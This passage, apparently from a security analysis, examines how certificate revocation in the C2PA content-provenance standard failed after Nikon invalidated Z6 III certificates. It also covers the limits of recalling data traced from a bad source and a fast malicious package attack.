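Revocation, in which an issuer declares a certificate invalid, has the weakest record of the three in these cases. Nikon announced in September 2025 that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the Z6 III. PetaPixel found that the available validation tools did not check for revocation by default, so they continued to accept Horshack's images. When users forced the check, the images failed as they should. In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues reported that an Adobe tool still accepted the AI image more than six months after the revocation. Another tool rejected it, but neither told the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate. (They date the revocation to November 2025, though "more than six months" fits Nikon's September announcement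 better.)

C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional because looking up a certificate online can reveal which one a person is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloadable lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but C2PA forbids them. They found that the latest version of the specification, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

Revocation also affects honest users. Nikon told its customers that the credentials on photos they had already taken no longer counted as proof of provenance. An issuer can in principle withdraw only the signatures made after a theft or a flaw began, but this requires a reliable record of when each signature was made. Golaszewski and colleagues showed that an attacker can replace the timestamp in C2PA, which can make a forged item appear to predate the theft.

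Recall means finding and correcting everything that came from a bad source. Section 3 described how a database can do this by changing one value, provided it tracked every copy. If the company has a 90% chance of logging each copying step, independently of the others, it can trace only about 73% of the records that are three steps from the source (0.9³). An attacker can lower that share by copying the data outside the logged systems. In science, honest researchers could spread the damage by using a planted dataset in their papers, and a recall would depend on each of them having named the exact dataset and version.

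A fast attack also limits what a recall can do. The attackers published the malicious TanStack packages within minutes, and SLSA reports that the code spread to more than 170 packages, including some from other organisations. Withdrawing a package prevents new installations, but it doesn't recover passwords that the code has already stolen.
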